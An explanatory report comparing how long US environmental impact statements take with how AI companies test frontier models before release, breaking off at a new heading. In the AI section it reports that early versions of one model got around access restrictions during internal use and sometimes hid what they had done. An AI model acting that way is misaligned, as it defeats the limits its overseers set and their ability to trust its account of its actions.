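# Review time and the influence of internal analysts in environmental review and AI model release

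## Environmental review and AI model release, step by step

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's likely effects on the environment before approving it. This environmental review applies to the government's own projects, such as logging in a national forest, and to private projects that need a federal permit, such as a pipeline. The most thorough kind of review, an environmental impact statement (EIS), usually takes more than two years. Companies that build artificial intelligence also study their products for possible harm before releasing them, but on a much shorter schedule. Developers of frontier models, which are among the most generally capable models of their time, release new ones every few months.

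In both settings, many of the analysts who look for harm work for the organisation that wants to go ahead. A wildlife biologist in the US Forest Service assesses a timber sale that her own agency has proposed, and a safety researcher at an AI company tests a model that his colleagues want to sell. The decision maker, an official or executive, decides whether to approve the project or release. An analyst's finding can affect that choice only if it arrives while the decision maker is still able and willing to act on it.

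### Which projects get an impact statement

Few federal actions reach an EIS. Under the current rules of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which includes the Forest Service, staff first ask whether NEPA applies at all (eCFR's *National Environment Policy Act*, 2026). If it does, they look for a categorical exclusion, which covers routine actions that normally have no significant environmental effects and so need no detailed study. The department has 87 of these exclusions. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026), 48 of them require an official to explain in writing why the exclusion fits, and the other 39 require no written record. The official also considers whether "extraordinary circumstances", such as a Native American religious site on the land, call for a closer look.

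If no exclusion fits, staff prepare an environmental assessment (EA) when they expect no significant effects or cannot tell whether there will be any. The EA is a shorter study that ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to prepare a full EIS. When significant effects look likely from the start, staff go straight to the EIS.

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, estimates in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) that agencies complete about 99% of their reviews through EAs or categorical exclusions. The multi-year review that people usually associate with NEPA is therefore the exception, but agencies use it for the projects with the largest expected effects.

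### From notice of intent to record of decision

Until recently, every federal agency followed much the same steps, because the council had set them in its 1978 regulations. The council rescinded those regulations in 2025, and agencies have since written their own procedures. USDA's version took effect in April 2026 and governs any EIS whose notice of intent appeared after July 2 of that year. It may not last. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* lists a lawsuit by the Center for Biological Diversity and others asking a federal court in California to strike it down. Because an EIS takes so long, nearly all the completed ones date from the old system, so this section notes how the old and new procedures differ at each step.

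Stern and Predmore (2012), in *The importance of team functioning to natural resource planning outcomes*, surveyed the leaders of 489 Forest Service reviews and described how the agency divides the work. An interdisciplinary team of specialists, such as biologists, ecologists and recreation specialists, carries out the study, and one of them usually also leads the team. A "line officer" outside the team, typically the district ranger or the forest supervisor, makes the decision and has wide discretion over how closely to follow the team's work. Some line officers put a staff officer between themselves and the team. A team leader can therefore spend years on a project and still depend on someone else to read the result and act on it.

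The public stage of an EIS begins when the agency publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), the notice must state the project's purpose and need, the proposed action, any alternatives already known, the main issues for study and a schedule. It must also invite public comments. WilmerHale points out that this is now the only point in the process where the department has to do so.

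The next step is scoping, in which the agency decides what the study will cover. The council's 1978 rules (Federal Register, 1978) called for scoping to start as early as possible, usually soon after the decision to prepare an EIS, and to be part of the agency's other planning. A hydrologist who knew of an unstable slope could raise it then, before anyone had planned a road across it. USDA has made scoping optional, and officials who do it can choose how.

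The team then develops alternatives. One is always "no action", in which the agency does not carry out the project. The others have to be technically and economically feasible and meet the stated purpose and need, so a narrow statement of purpose rules out many options. For a timber sale, the alternatives might include a smaller cut, or the same cut without new roads. Analysts have much of their practical influence at this stage, because a workable alternative gives the line officer something to choose besides approval and refusal.

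For each alternative, the specialists estimate the effects on what they know about, such as wildlife, streams, soils and local jobs. They identify unavoidable harm, ways to reduce other harm, and any resources the project would permanently use up. They also compare these effects with what would happen if the agency did nothing. USDA staff do not have to do new scientific research unless it is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are reasonable. A biologist who wants two more seasons of bird surveys therefore has to show that the agency needs them to make a reasoned choice.

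The project is supposed to wait during the review. Under Department policy in the eCFR, an agency takes no action that would damage the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives until the review is finished, except in emergencies. A private applicant may still prepare plans and designs, and if it is seeking federal money, the agency may allow it to buy land or order equipment with a long delivery time.

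Under the older system, the agency then published a draft EIS and took comments on it, so outsiders, including scientists and other agencies, could read the analysis while it could still be changed. USDA now lets the responsible official decide whether to publish a draft. The agency must still request comments from federal bodies with legal authority or special expertise, and from the state, tribal and local agencies that set environmental standards. Officials can respond to a substantive comment by changing the proposal, adding an alternative, improving the analysis or correcting a fact, or they can briefly explain why they are taking no action.

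The final EIS may be up to 150 pages long, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex proposal, not counting citations and appendices. The new rules let a project's applicant prepare the document, in which case the official must evaluate it independently and the agency's own specialists may review it instead of writing it.

The last step is the record of decision, in which the line officer states which alternative the agency has chosen and what it considered in choosing. The council created this document in 1978 because it had found that decision makers were ignoring the studies. Almost thirty years later, the Forest Service quoted the complaint in a notice, *National Environmental Policy Act; implementation*, which said that agencies had too often produced bulky statements that were "not used by the decision-maker". The council's rules generally made agencies wait at least 30 days between the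 final EIS and the record of decision. USDA officials can now put both in a single document. Work may start once the Environmental Protection Agency has announced the EIS and the department has published its decision and notified those who took part.

### Study without a veto

None of these steps stops an agency from choosing a harmful project. NEPA requires agencies to study the effects of their actions and publish the results, but not to reduce the harm or pick the least damaging alternative. As Bagley (2026) writes in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, the act "just requires agencies to think before they act." A line officer could read that a new road will fill a trout stream with silt, publish the finding, and approve the road.

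Other laws may forbid the project. The Endangered Species Act, for example, prohibits killing protected animals. Opponents can also sue, and a judge may set the decision aside if the agency's reasoning was arbitrary. But for the analyst inside the agency, NEPA mainly provides a chance to persuade the line officer. She has a role in the process and time to make her case, and the officer must give written reasons at the end.

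### From training run to launch

AI companies have no single prescribed sequence for releasing models, and practice varies by company and by model. The clearest accounts here come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this text as a mix of public information from the internet, other datasets, and material generated by other models. In post-training, developers train the model further to be an assistant that behaves as they want. They save copies during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and testers can examine each one while training continues. Some are "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which let testers see what the model can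 do when it doesn't refuse.

The model therefore keeps changing during the review, and a slow test may have to use an older checkpoint than the one the company releases. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, the studies of biological risk that relied on human participants took longer than the automated tests, so the company ran them on an earlier checkpoint. It then compared automated test scores to check that the two versions were similar enough. This is a reasonable check, but it can only detect differences that the automated tests measure.

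The tests fall broadly into two groups. Capability tests measure what a model could do, such as find security holes in software or help someone make a biological weapon. Safety tests measure what it tends to do, such as deceive users or work around restrictions, and how well the safeguards hold. Many tests are automated. Others involve "red teaming", in which specialists try to draw dangerous help or bad behaviour out of the model, or "uplift trials", which measure how much the model improves people's performance on a task. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself and also gives access to outside groups, including government bodies.

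A company's own staff have often been working with a model for some time before the public sees it. During this stage, called internal use, employees set the model to write code, run experiments and do other real work on company systems. Anthropic used to allow internal use as soon as a checkpoint looked ready on the tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, it first held the model back from its coding tools for 24 hours while a team from several departments ran about a dozen quick checks. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation before lifting the block. Internal use began on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the system card came out. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute, a think tank, OpenAI took a comparable precaution with GPT-6 Astra by requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation (a test for unwanted behaviour) and then restricting it for a period before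 staff could use it as a coding agent. An EIS has no real equivalent of this stage, because a road does not carry traffic while its environmental effects are still being studied.

A company decides whether to release a model with reference to its safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The Responsible Scaling Officer then makes the final decision on how the new model affects the company's overall assessment of risk.

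Crossing a threshold in a framework does not necessarily stop a release. Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It then released Astra as its first model at that level, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* calls significantly strengthened. Frameworks go further than NEPA by tying a dangerous finding to safeguards as well as disclosure, but the company writes the framework and can revise it. A company can also be more cautious than its policy requires, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

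The company publishes the test results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the reasons for the release decision. Some cards run to more than 200 pages. The content resembles that of an EIS, but an agency announces an EIS at the start of the work, while a system card normally comes out on launch day. OpenAI published some material on Astra's cyber risks in advance but left further details of its testing for the card "at launch". An outside expert who finds a weakness in the card is therefore usually commenting on a decision the company has already made.

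After launch, companies can still open access in stages, tighten or loosen safeguards, and amend the system card. Anthropic made mostly small corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. OpenAI (2026) made more substantial changes to the card for Astra after launch, adding results from updated alignment evaluations in late September and, a week later, an appendix on a new line of always-on agents that run on the model.

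Mythos Preview shows that a discovery's influence depends on when in this sequence it occurs. The 24-hour check found no evidence that the model was pursuing hidden goals. The most worrying behaviour emerged later, during internal use, when early versions got around restrictions on their access and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic changed the training several times in response and reports that the final version behaves much better. The discovery therefore came too late to affect the decision to use the model internally, but early enough to change what the partners received. Timing matters in the same way for a Forest Service hydrologist, whose warning about a slope may reach the line officer before the road is mapped or after the contractor has ordered the gravel.

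## How long environmental reviews take, and what deadlines have changed

The most complete figures on how long an environmental impact statement (EIS) takes come from a January 2025 report by the Council on Environmental Quality, which covers 1,903 statements that federal agencies finished between 2010 and 2024. The median time from the notice of intent to the final EIS fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Over the same period, the share finished within two years rose from 24% to 41%.

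Part of that improvement comes from the choice of 2019 as the starting year, since reviews that ended that year were unusually slow. The median for 2010 to 2018 was 3.2 years, and the 2024 figure is only 20% shorter than the figure for 2010 alone. The median also didn't fall steadily. It reached 2.5 years by 2021, rose to 2.8 in 2022, then fell again.

Some reviews take far longer than the median. Over the fifteen years, agencies finished 542 statements, fewer than three in ten, within two years of starting. Another 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

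Review times also vary widely by agency. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) gives separate figures for each agency, here counting time up to the record of decision. The Forest Service, which completed more statements than any other agency, had a median of 2.9 years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines and licenses dams, had a median of 2.3 years. The median was 5.3 years at the Army Corps of Engineers and 6.7 years at the Federal Highway Administration.

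Environmental assessments (EAs) are much quicker, though the data are limited. No comprehensive government-wide figures exist, so the Council on Environmental Quality cites the Department of Transportation, where the average EA took 9.6 months. That average covers only EAs both started and finished between 2021 and 2023. Because it excludes any that continued into 2024, the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Most federal actions need neither document. *NEPA by the Numbers*, an analysis by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, examined about 31,500 energy-related reviews and found that 91% were categorical exclusions.

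### Two years or four

When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed new deadlines for its own reviews in June 2026, it put the average time for an EIS at four years. EPA (2026) gave no source for the figure, which is nearly twice the council's 2.2 years. Both numbers can be right. The council's data give several answers, depending on the kind of average, the point at which the clock stops and the years included:

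| Final EIS published in | Time from notice of intent to | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2018 | record of decision | 4.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 2010–2018 | final EIS | not reported | 3.2 years |
| 2021–2024 | record of decision | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 2021–2024 | final EIS | not reported | 2.4 years |
| 2024 | final EIS | not reported | 2.2 years |

EPA's four years is close to the mean of 3.8 years for 2021 to 2024. The median for the same period is 2.5 years. It falls to 2.4 years if the count stops at the final EIS, and to 2.2 if it also covers only 2024. Most of the gap between four years and 2.2 comes from using a mean rather than a median.

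The mean is higher than the median because of the very slow reviews. Suppose five reviews take 1.5, 2, 2.2, 3 and 12 years. The median, or middle value, is 2.2 years. The mean is 4.1 years, longer than four of the five reviews took. The council prefers the median for describing the typical EIS, and it is the better guide for a biologist wondering how long her next assignment will last. Someone budgeting for a whole agency needs the mean, because the budget must also cover staff for the twelve-year review. *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) also uses an average, of more than four years, in arguing that permitting has made American infrastructure slow and expensive.

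EPA's average document length of 661 pages should also be given with a date. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports the same average, taken from a council study of 656 statements from 2013 to 2018. The 661 pages exclude appendices, which averaged another 1,042 pages.

### What fills the time

The council's older data show that the average review lasted four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Agencies took roughly two years and eight months to get from the notice of intent to a draft EIS, a year and five months to answer public comments and complete the final version, and five months to reach a decision. Specialists do most of their surveys and modelling before the draft, so in principle they had more than two and a half years for that work.

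Agencies have not consistently recorded when they stop and restart work on an environmental impact statement, so nobody knows how much of the total time they spent working. The Council on Environmental Quality had to count idle time the same as working time. A review can stall because the applicant changes its plans, because Congress or another agency is slow to act, or because the project has become controversial. The council did not try to determine how often each of these happens.

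The figures also leave out work that agencies do before they publish a notice of intent, which is when the count begins. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, some agencies publish the notice only after considerable internal scoping, data gathering and talks with other agencies. Others make the applicant supply environmental information first. An agency that moves a year of stream surveys ahead of the notice will appear to have become a year faster, although its hydrologists are doing the same work. This omission matters more now that agencies have a legal deadline to meet.

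Money and local politics account for some of the delay, at least for roads. *The Role of the Environmental Review Process in Federally Funded Highway Projects*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service report, found that reviews may stop and restart for reasons unrelated to the environment. A state may run short of funds or decide that another road matters more. Residents may oppose the route, or the sponsor may change the project's scope late in the process, which can require specialists to study a different road.

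Other environmental laws also take up time. The Department of Transportation's policy is to complete all the environmental checks on a highway within the NEPA process, including those that other laws require, so a dispute with another agency over a wetland can lengthen the EIS even though NEPA did not create the requirement. Officials who complain about delay most often name the rules protecting parks, historic sites, wetlands and endangered species. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* points out that combining the reviews lets several agencies share one set of data and alternatives instead of each producing its own.

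Some of these other permits have their own deadlines, and people have found ways to avoid them. Under the Clean Water Act, a project that may discharge into protected waters needs a certification from the state, which has at most a year to decide. States could ask an applicant to withdraw and resubmit its request, which could restart the year. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026) reports that EPA announced a rule on December 2, 2026 that forbids states and tribes from asking applicants to do this.

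### Writing for the judge

Agencies also spend time making the EIS hard to attack in court. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 statements, and Bennon and Wilson note that most ran to fewer than 15 pages. The law's basic demand has changed little since then, but judges have interpreted it in thousands of pages of rulings. Bagley, a law professor, explains that the documents grow so long because a duty to "consider" something has no obvious stopping point. An agency can always study one more alternative or consult one more expert, and its lawyers can't predict which omission a judge will find unacceptable, so the cautious choice is to add another chapter.

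Longer reviews may help permits survive in court. Philip Rossetti of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that his organisation's 2021 research had found a relationship between the time an agency spent on an EIS and the permit's chances of surviving a legal challenge. In *Philip Rossetti Statement on the Record*, he concludes that the risk of a lawsuit encourages agencies to take longer. This relationship does not prove that the additional time caused permits to survive, but it gives agency lawyers an argument for requesting more time.

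Bennon and Wilson followed 355 large transport and energy projects whose environmental impact statements were completed between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 28% of them in court before construction, and 89% of those disputes included a claim under NEPA. The litigation rate was nearly two thirds for solar projects, 50% for pipelines, 38% for wind farms and 31% for transmission lines. According to Liscow, litigation takes a median of 18 months even when the opponents lose.

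However, the Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* found that opponents sued over only 1.5% of wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2021. The two findings cover different groups, because only 5% of wind and solar projects needed an EIS, while Bennon and Wilson studied large projects that had completed one. A developer whose solar farm needs an EIS still has good reason to expect a lawsuit.

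Bennon and Wilson also found that energy projects with more private money tended to have shorter reviews and more litigation, while publicly funded transport projects tended to have longer reviews and less litigation. These correlations could mean that a longer review gives some protection against lawsuits. They could also arise because highway agencies are slow for other reasons, such as waiting for public funds, and opponents are more inclined to sue a private company.

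### How much of the delay comes from NEPA

Researchers disagree about whether NEPA deserves its reputation for delaying projects. The Congressional Research Service found little evidence that it was a major cause of highway delay. About 96% of the projects that the Federal Highway Administration approved had no significant environmental effects and needed only limited review. When environmental requirements did delay a project, they generally came from laws other than NEPA. However, the service described the available evidence as largely anecdotal, and states generally did not track how long a project took from planning to construction.

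Later work on other agencies has produced similar findings. Researchers at the University of Utah College of Law examined about 40,000 Forest Service reviews and traced delays mostly to causes outside the regulations. In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (2025), Adelman, Engels and colleagues reject the assumption that federal reviews and permits cause most project delays and failures. In a survey cited by the Environmental Law Institute, wind and solar developers blamed environmental regulations for delays in fewer than 15% of projects. The institute itself attributes delays to a shortage of agency staff and poor coordination.

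Bagley reviewed the evidence in November 2026 and came to a different view. He calls federal permitting "a substantial drag on infrastructure development", citing the length and cost of reviews, the frequency of lawsuits, what developers say about their investment decisions, and studies of similar state laws. American construction costs also rose sharply around the time these laws took effect. He admits that none of this gives a reliable estimate of how large the burden is, because projects differ in too many ways and officials might carry out many of the same studies even if Congress repealed the laws.

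These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The Congressional Research Service asked how NEPA alone affected highway projects, most of which were small. Bagley asks how all the federal permitting laws together affect major infrastructure, and he includes projects that nobody proposed because the process looked too risky. A survey of delayed projects cannot find those, but there are signs that they exist. Agencies completed 1,776 EISs in 1976, 577 in 1984, and fewer than 170 a year in the 2010s. Bennon and Wilson attribute the decline partly to agencies and developers pursuing fewer projects that need an EIS, and partly to agencies and developers designing projects to stay below the threshold.

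The evidence so far suggests that NEPA does little to explain why an ordinary road repair is late, but much more to explain why the largest reviews take so long. Even for projects that need those reviews, NEPA only partly explains the delays. All 355 projects that Bennon and Wilson studied had completed an EIS, but fewer than half were built and operating by the time of the study.

How a deadline affects the people who write environmental reviews depends on why the reviews take so long. If a review is long because the project had no funding for two years, a time limit may not take away any time the specialists were using. If it is long because the lawyers want every chapter to survive a lawsuit, a time limit doesn't remove that pressure, and staff have to save time elsewhere. They might, for example, skip a second season of fish counts.

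### Deadlines and page limits since 2023

Congress first wrote deadlines into NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023. Agencies have two years to complete an EIS and one year for an EA, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla's *EPA Proposes Streamlined NEPA Procedures*. The act also limits an EIS to 150 pages and an EA to 75. An agency that cannot finish in time may extend the deadline but must specify by how much.

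The council had already set the same time targets and page limits in a 2020 regulation, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026), an online tracker of reviews and policy changes. The limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals, dates from the council's 1978 rules. Senior officials could approve a longer document, and the average EIS reached 661 pages while that limit was in force. Congress made the limits harder to ignore by putting them in the statute. Appendices still don't count towards the total, so a soil scientist's analysis may be kept in full but moved to the back, where a busy official is less likely to read it.

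A two-year deadline would also affect some agencies much more than others. Compared with the medians for 2010 to 2018, it would shorten a typical Forest Service EIS by less than a year and a typical highway EIS by more than four years. Highway agencies would have to change how they work or do more of the work before the notice of intent.

In July 2025 Congress began allowing applicants to pay 125% of the cost of a review to receive an EIS within a year or an EA within 180 days. The fee could in principle pay for more specialists, but the deadlines leave at most one chance to do any study that depends on the seasons, such as a survey of migrating birds.

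The Department of the Interior has gone furthest in shortening reviews. 100 Percent Fed Up's *President Trump’s Permitting Overhaul Just Hit A Major New Milestone* (2026) relays a June 30, 2026 release in which the White House said the department's emergency procedures can clear domestic energy and critical mineral projects in less than 28 days. That figure describes what the procedures allow, not the average time of completed reviews. Four weeks is too short for almost any new fieldwork, so a specialist would have to rely on existing surveys and what she already knew about the site.

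The Department of the Interior has also rewritten its ordinary rules. According to the notice announcing its final rule, it waited until the council had finished repealing the government-wide regulations in January 2026.

EPA proposed its rule later, on June 24, 2026. The rule would require the agency to finish an EIS within two years and certify that it had met its deadlines. It would set the same page limits as USDA's rules and, like them, make publishing a draft optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The proposal does not appear to be final. Johansson (2026), in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*, found no evidence that EPA had finalised it by November 26, and the rule the agency announced the following week concerned water certification.

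Even if finalized, the rule would have a modest direct effect. E&amp;E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* reported that the agency described the revisions as "minor changes", many of them meant to align its procedures with the 2023 and 2025 laws. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that most of EPA's actions are already exempt from NEPA.

Agencies also need enough staff to meet deadlines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must give agencies enough money to restore their staff if it wants them to handle permits well. If an agency has one hydrologist for six projects, a shorter deadline gives her less time for each.

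### Changing what agencies fear

Bagley expects time limits to do little, because most of the cost comes from the precautions agencies and developers take to avoid losing in court. Brookings, which published Liscow's paper, says the recent limits have helped but that little has been done about the underlying causes. On either view, changes in the courts could matter more than time limits.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. Opponents argued that the federal board that approved the railway should have looked more closely at the drilling and refining it would encourage. The Court ruled that the board did not have to, and told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about the scope of an environmental study.

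The ruling could shorten reviews because agencies have fewer effects to study and less reason to study the rest in extra detail to guard against lawsuits. EPA's proposal already relies on it. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Narrows NEPA Analysis for Climate Impacts* explains that the agency would generally leave out effects that are remote in time or place, or that follow from a long chain of causes. The centre warns that this gives EPA grounds to exclude much of a project's contribution to climate change. Some of the time saved would then come from doing less climate analysis.

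It is less clear how much the ruling will reassure agency lawyers. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, notes that the Supreme Court has decided eighteen NEPA cases and environmental plaintiffs have lost all of them. Agencies still wrote very long statements because most cases end in the lower courts, where the outcome was harder to predict. Early results in those courts favour the government. In the 2025 cases that the National Association of Environmental Professionals counted, agencies won 12 disputes over an EIS outright and 2 in part. They did less well with the shorter EAs, winning 9, partly winning 4 and losing 2. That difference may encourage nervous officials to choose the longer document.

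Congress then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which limits lawsuits over environmental reviews. President Trump signed it on December 3, 2026, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Opponents now have 150 days to sue, down from up to six years, and only people who commented during the public comment period may sue. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that a court that finds a flaw can now only send the review back to the agency for correction. Previously, the court could cancel the approval and halt construction.

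Bagley published his paper a month before the law passed, and he wrote that statutes of limitations would do little. The limit on what courts can order seems closer to the changes he thinks would work. An agency that risks only having to correct a chapter has much less reason to spend an extra year perfecting it. If he is right about the cause of the delay, this limit could shorten reviews more than the 2023 deadlines have.

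The law could also weaken the analysts' position. Before it passed, a biologist who wanted her warning in the EIS could tell her manager that the agency might lose the whole project if the warning was left out. That argument is much weaker now that a court can only send the review back. *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026), written for the environmental law group Earthjustice before the bill passed, goes further and predicts that NEPA will become virtually impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies in court. Supporters emphasise other parts of the package. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) says the bill would put public comment into the statute, which matters now that several agencies have made publishing a draft optional.

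Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures again. Many of them finished the last round only this year.

### What the deadlines have done so far

Most of the fall in the median came before Congress set deadlines in 2023, so the fall does not show that the deadlines work. The median dropped from 3.6 years to 2.5 between 2019 and 2021. In January 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality cautioned that the statutory limit was less than two years old and that no data were yet available on its effect. Many of the statements that agencies finished in 2024 had begun under the old rules.

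Looking only at the newer reviews would not solve the problem, because the slow ones were still under way at the end of 2024 and would not appear in the figures. An EIS started after the law passed could be complete by then only if it had taken about a year and a half or less. The council suggests survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Here, that would mean following every review that began in a given year and including the unfinished ones by recording how long each has lasted so far.

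The Clean Air Task Force found that the page limits were associated with a "real, but modest" reduction in the length of energy-related statements. Its analysis used a collection of about 120,000 NEPA documents from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research centre. It also found shorter review times where agencies built on an earlier, broader study.

None of these measurements covers the quality of the analysis. An EIS that shrinks by a hundred pages may have lost repetition or its only serious discussion of a landslide risk, and the page count would be the same in either case. Results in court are not much better as a guide, because judges have been checking whether an agency followed the law rather than whether its predictions were accurate. Since *Seven County*, they have also been deferring more to the agency on how much it needed to study.

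Even the time savings are hard to judge. The Congressional Research Service noted that extra time spent on environmental problems early in a highway project may speed up final design and construction, when changes cost more. A shorter review could therefore cause delays later, for example if a bridge has to be redesigned. Researchers would have to compare what each EIS predicted with what happened, for projects reviewed before and after the deadlines took effect, but many of the later projects have not been built yet.

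## Whether the review starts before the decision is made

A review can last for years and still come too late to change the decision. A biologist who has four years to study a planned highway might discover in the third year that the route runs through a rare toad's breeding pond. If the state bought the land along that route in the first year, she will probably get a fence and a tunnel for the toads rather than a new route.

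The analyst's real deadline is the commitment point, after which the organisation would lose more by changing course than it will in practice accept. This point can fall well before the record of decision. Marcot (2012), writing about decision science in forestry, uses a 1966 definition of a decision as an "irrevocable allocation of resources", as opposed to a mental commitment. On that definition, a forest supervisor who privately favours one route hasn't yet decided, but signing the construction contract would be a decision even if the record of decision were still a year away.

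Many commitments build up gradually between those two extremes. The U.S. Forest Service noticed this in its forest-wide planning, where staff's earlier procedural decisions narrowed the options for the final one. Work already done adds to the commitment. In *Factors Influencing Line Officers' Decisions About National Environmental Policy Act*, MacGregor and Seesholtz (2008) report from interviews with 12 district rangers that rangers can inherit half-finished projects, and that dropping one can cause trouble with staff who have put a lot of effort into it.

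### A simple timing test

A finding can change a project only if it passes this test:

start date + time to reach the finding + time to redesign = a date before the commitment point

In a hypothetical dam project, engineers are due to finalize the design at month 24, and the environmental team starts work at month 18. The team needs 12 months to establish that the dam will block a salmon run, and the engineers need another 6 to design a solution. The solution is ready at month 36, 12 months after the design deadline.

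The team would have had to start before month 6 to be in time. Working faster would hardly have helped, because the redesign alone takes all six months between the start of the review and the commitment point. Two more years would not have helped either. An AI company has the same timing problem if it schedules a launch before its testers have finished.

The test depends on how soon the team reaches the finding, not on how long the whole review takes. A hydrologist on a four-year review may spot the unstable slope in her first month. A project also has more than one commitment point. An agency usually fixes the location of a dam long before it chooses the screens that keep fish out of the turbines, so a study that comes too late to change the dam's location may still lead to better screens.

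### GAO's 1977 audit

In May 1976 Jennings Randolph, who chaired the Senate's public works committee, asked Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), how much time and money impact statements took. GAO (1977) examined 29 statements that four agencies had completed between January 1975 and July 1976, for projects with construction costs of about $2.2 billion. It compared each statement's progress with the project's progress through planning, design and construction. During planning, an agency decides whether to build, where to build, and what the alternatives are.

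In all 29 cases the agency finished planning before it finished the statement. The statements took an average of 31 months, including periods when little or nothing happened. In 11 cases the agency went ahead with at least one major decision before the statement was ready, and in five it held up the project to wait for the statement. The other 13 avoided both problems, mostly because construction had begun before NEPA took effect or because the project was already waiting for something else, such as money.

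| Agency | Statements | Average time | Decision came first | Project delayed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Corps of Engineers | 11 | 32 months | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| General Services Administration | 4 | 37 months | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 5 | 8 months | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Federal Highway Administration | 9 | 41 months | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| All four | 29 | 31 months | 11 | 5 | 13 |

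The length of a review is a poor guide to whether it came in time. The General Services Administration, which builds federal office buildings, spent more than three years on a typical statement but made decisions before all four of its statements. The highway agency's reviews were the longest, and none came after a major decision, although a shortage of funds had stalled many of its projects anyway. EPA's reviews took only eight months, but the agency joined its sewage projects after the local authorities had drawn up their plans. Two of those projects then waited 10 and 17 months for a statement.

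The Lower Monumental Dam, on the Snake River in Washington State, shows how a review can fall behind. While Corps staff prepared the statement on adding three generating units to the dam, the Corps designed the addition, obtained the money, signed contracts and told the builders to start. The builders had been working on the powerhouse for about a year when the statement was finished. Corps officials told GAO that they had not always known, when construction began, that a statement was incomplete, and that procurement schedules had sometimes overtaken them. They also said the money for the extra units had arrived sooner than expected. This meant that the commitment point in the timing test came earlier, but the review was not moved up to match.

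The General Services Administration had a different reason. Its draft statements named the town where a building would go, but not the possible sites, because officials feared that speculators would buy them. The final statement covered only the site the agency had already chosen, so outsiders could not comment on a specific site until after the choice was made.

According to GAO, when the review starts late, an official must either stop the project until the statement is ready, which may raise costs and delay the benefits, or continue and let the statement become a formality. GAO also said that information has less effect once an official has taken a position, because by then he has probably formed a bias, defended the plan to his superiors, and moved the project past the natural point for considering anything new.

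The late statements still had some effect. Agency officials told GAO that the process had directly changed 10 of the 29 projects and indirectly changed five. The Corps changed where it dumped dredged material and laid gravel to help migrating fish. Highway planners preserved an archaeological site and gave cyclists access to a road. The indirect changes, such as screens to help fish pass and trees preserved on river banks, came from lessons that staff had learned on earlier statements. These are the officials' own accounts, and GAO does not report how much harm the changes prevented. All of the examples are details that an agency can still change after it has chosen the site, and none involves cancelling a project or moving it somewhere else.

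GAO advised agencies to prepare the statement during planning and finish it in time to go through approval with the proposal. It cited EPA's San Francisco office, where the consultant who planned a sewage plant for a local authority also worked on the environmental study. The draft statement came out with the finished plan, and EPA could award the design money three months later. Under EPA's standard process, staff began the statement only after about a year of planning, then needed at least 10 more months to complete it. Starting early therefore saved time and gave the findings a better chance of shaping the plan.

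An important limitation of the audit is that most of the 29 projects were already past planning when NEPA took effect in 1970, so nobody could have prepared their statements at the right time. The Corps argued that it was prudent to continue such projects because stopping them would have been slow and expensive. That argument doesn't apply to the General Services Administration, which had done most of its planning after the law took effect. The council's 1978 rules, which called for early scoping, came out the year after the audit.

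### When line officers make up their minds

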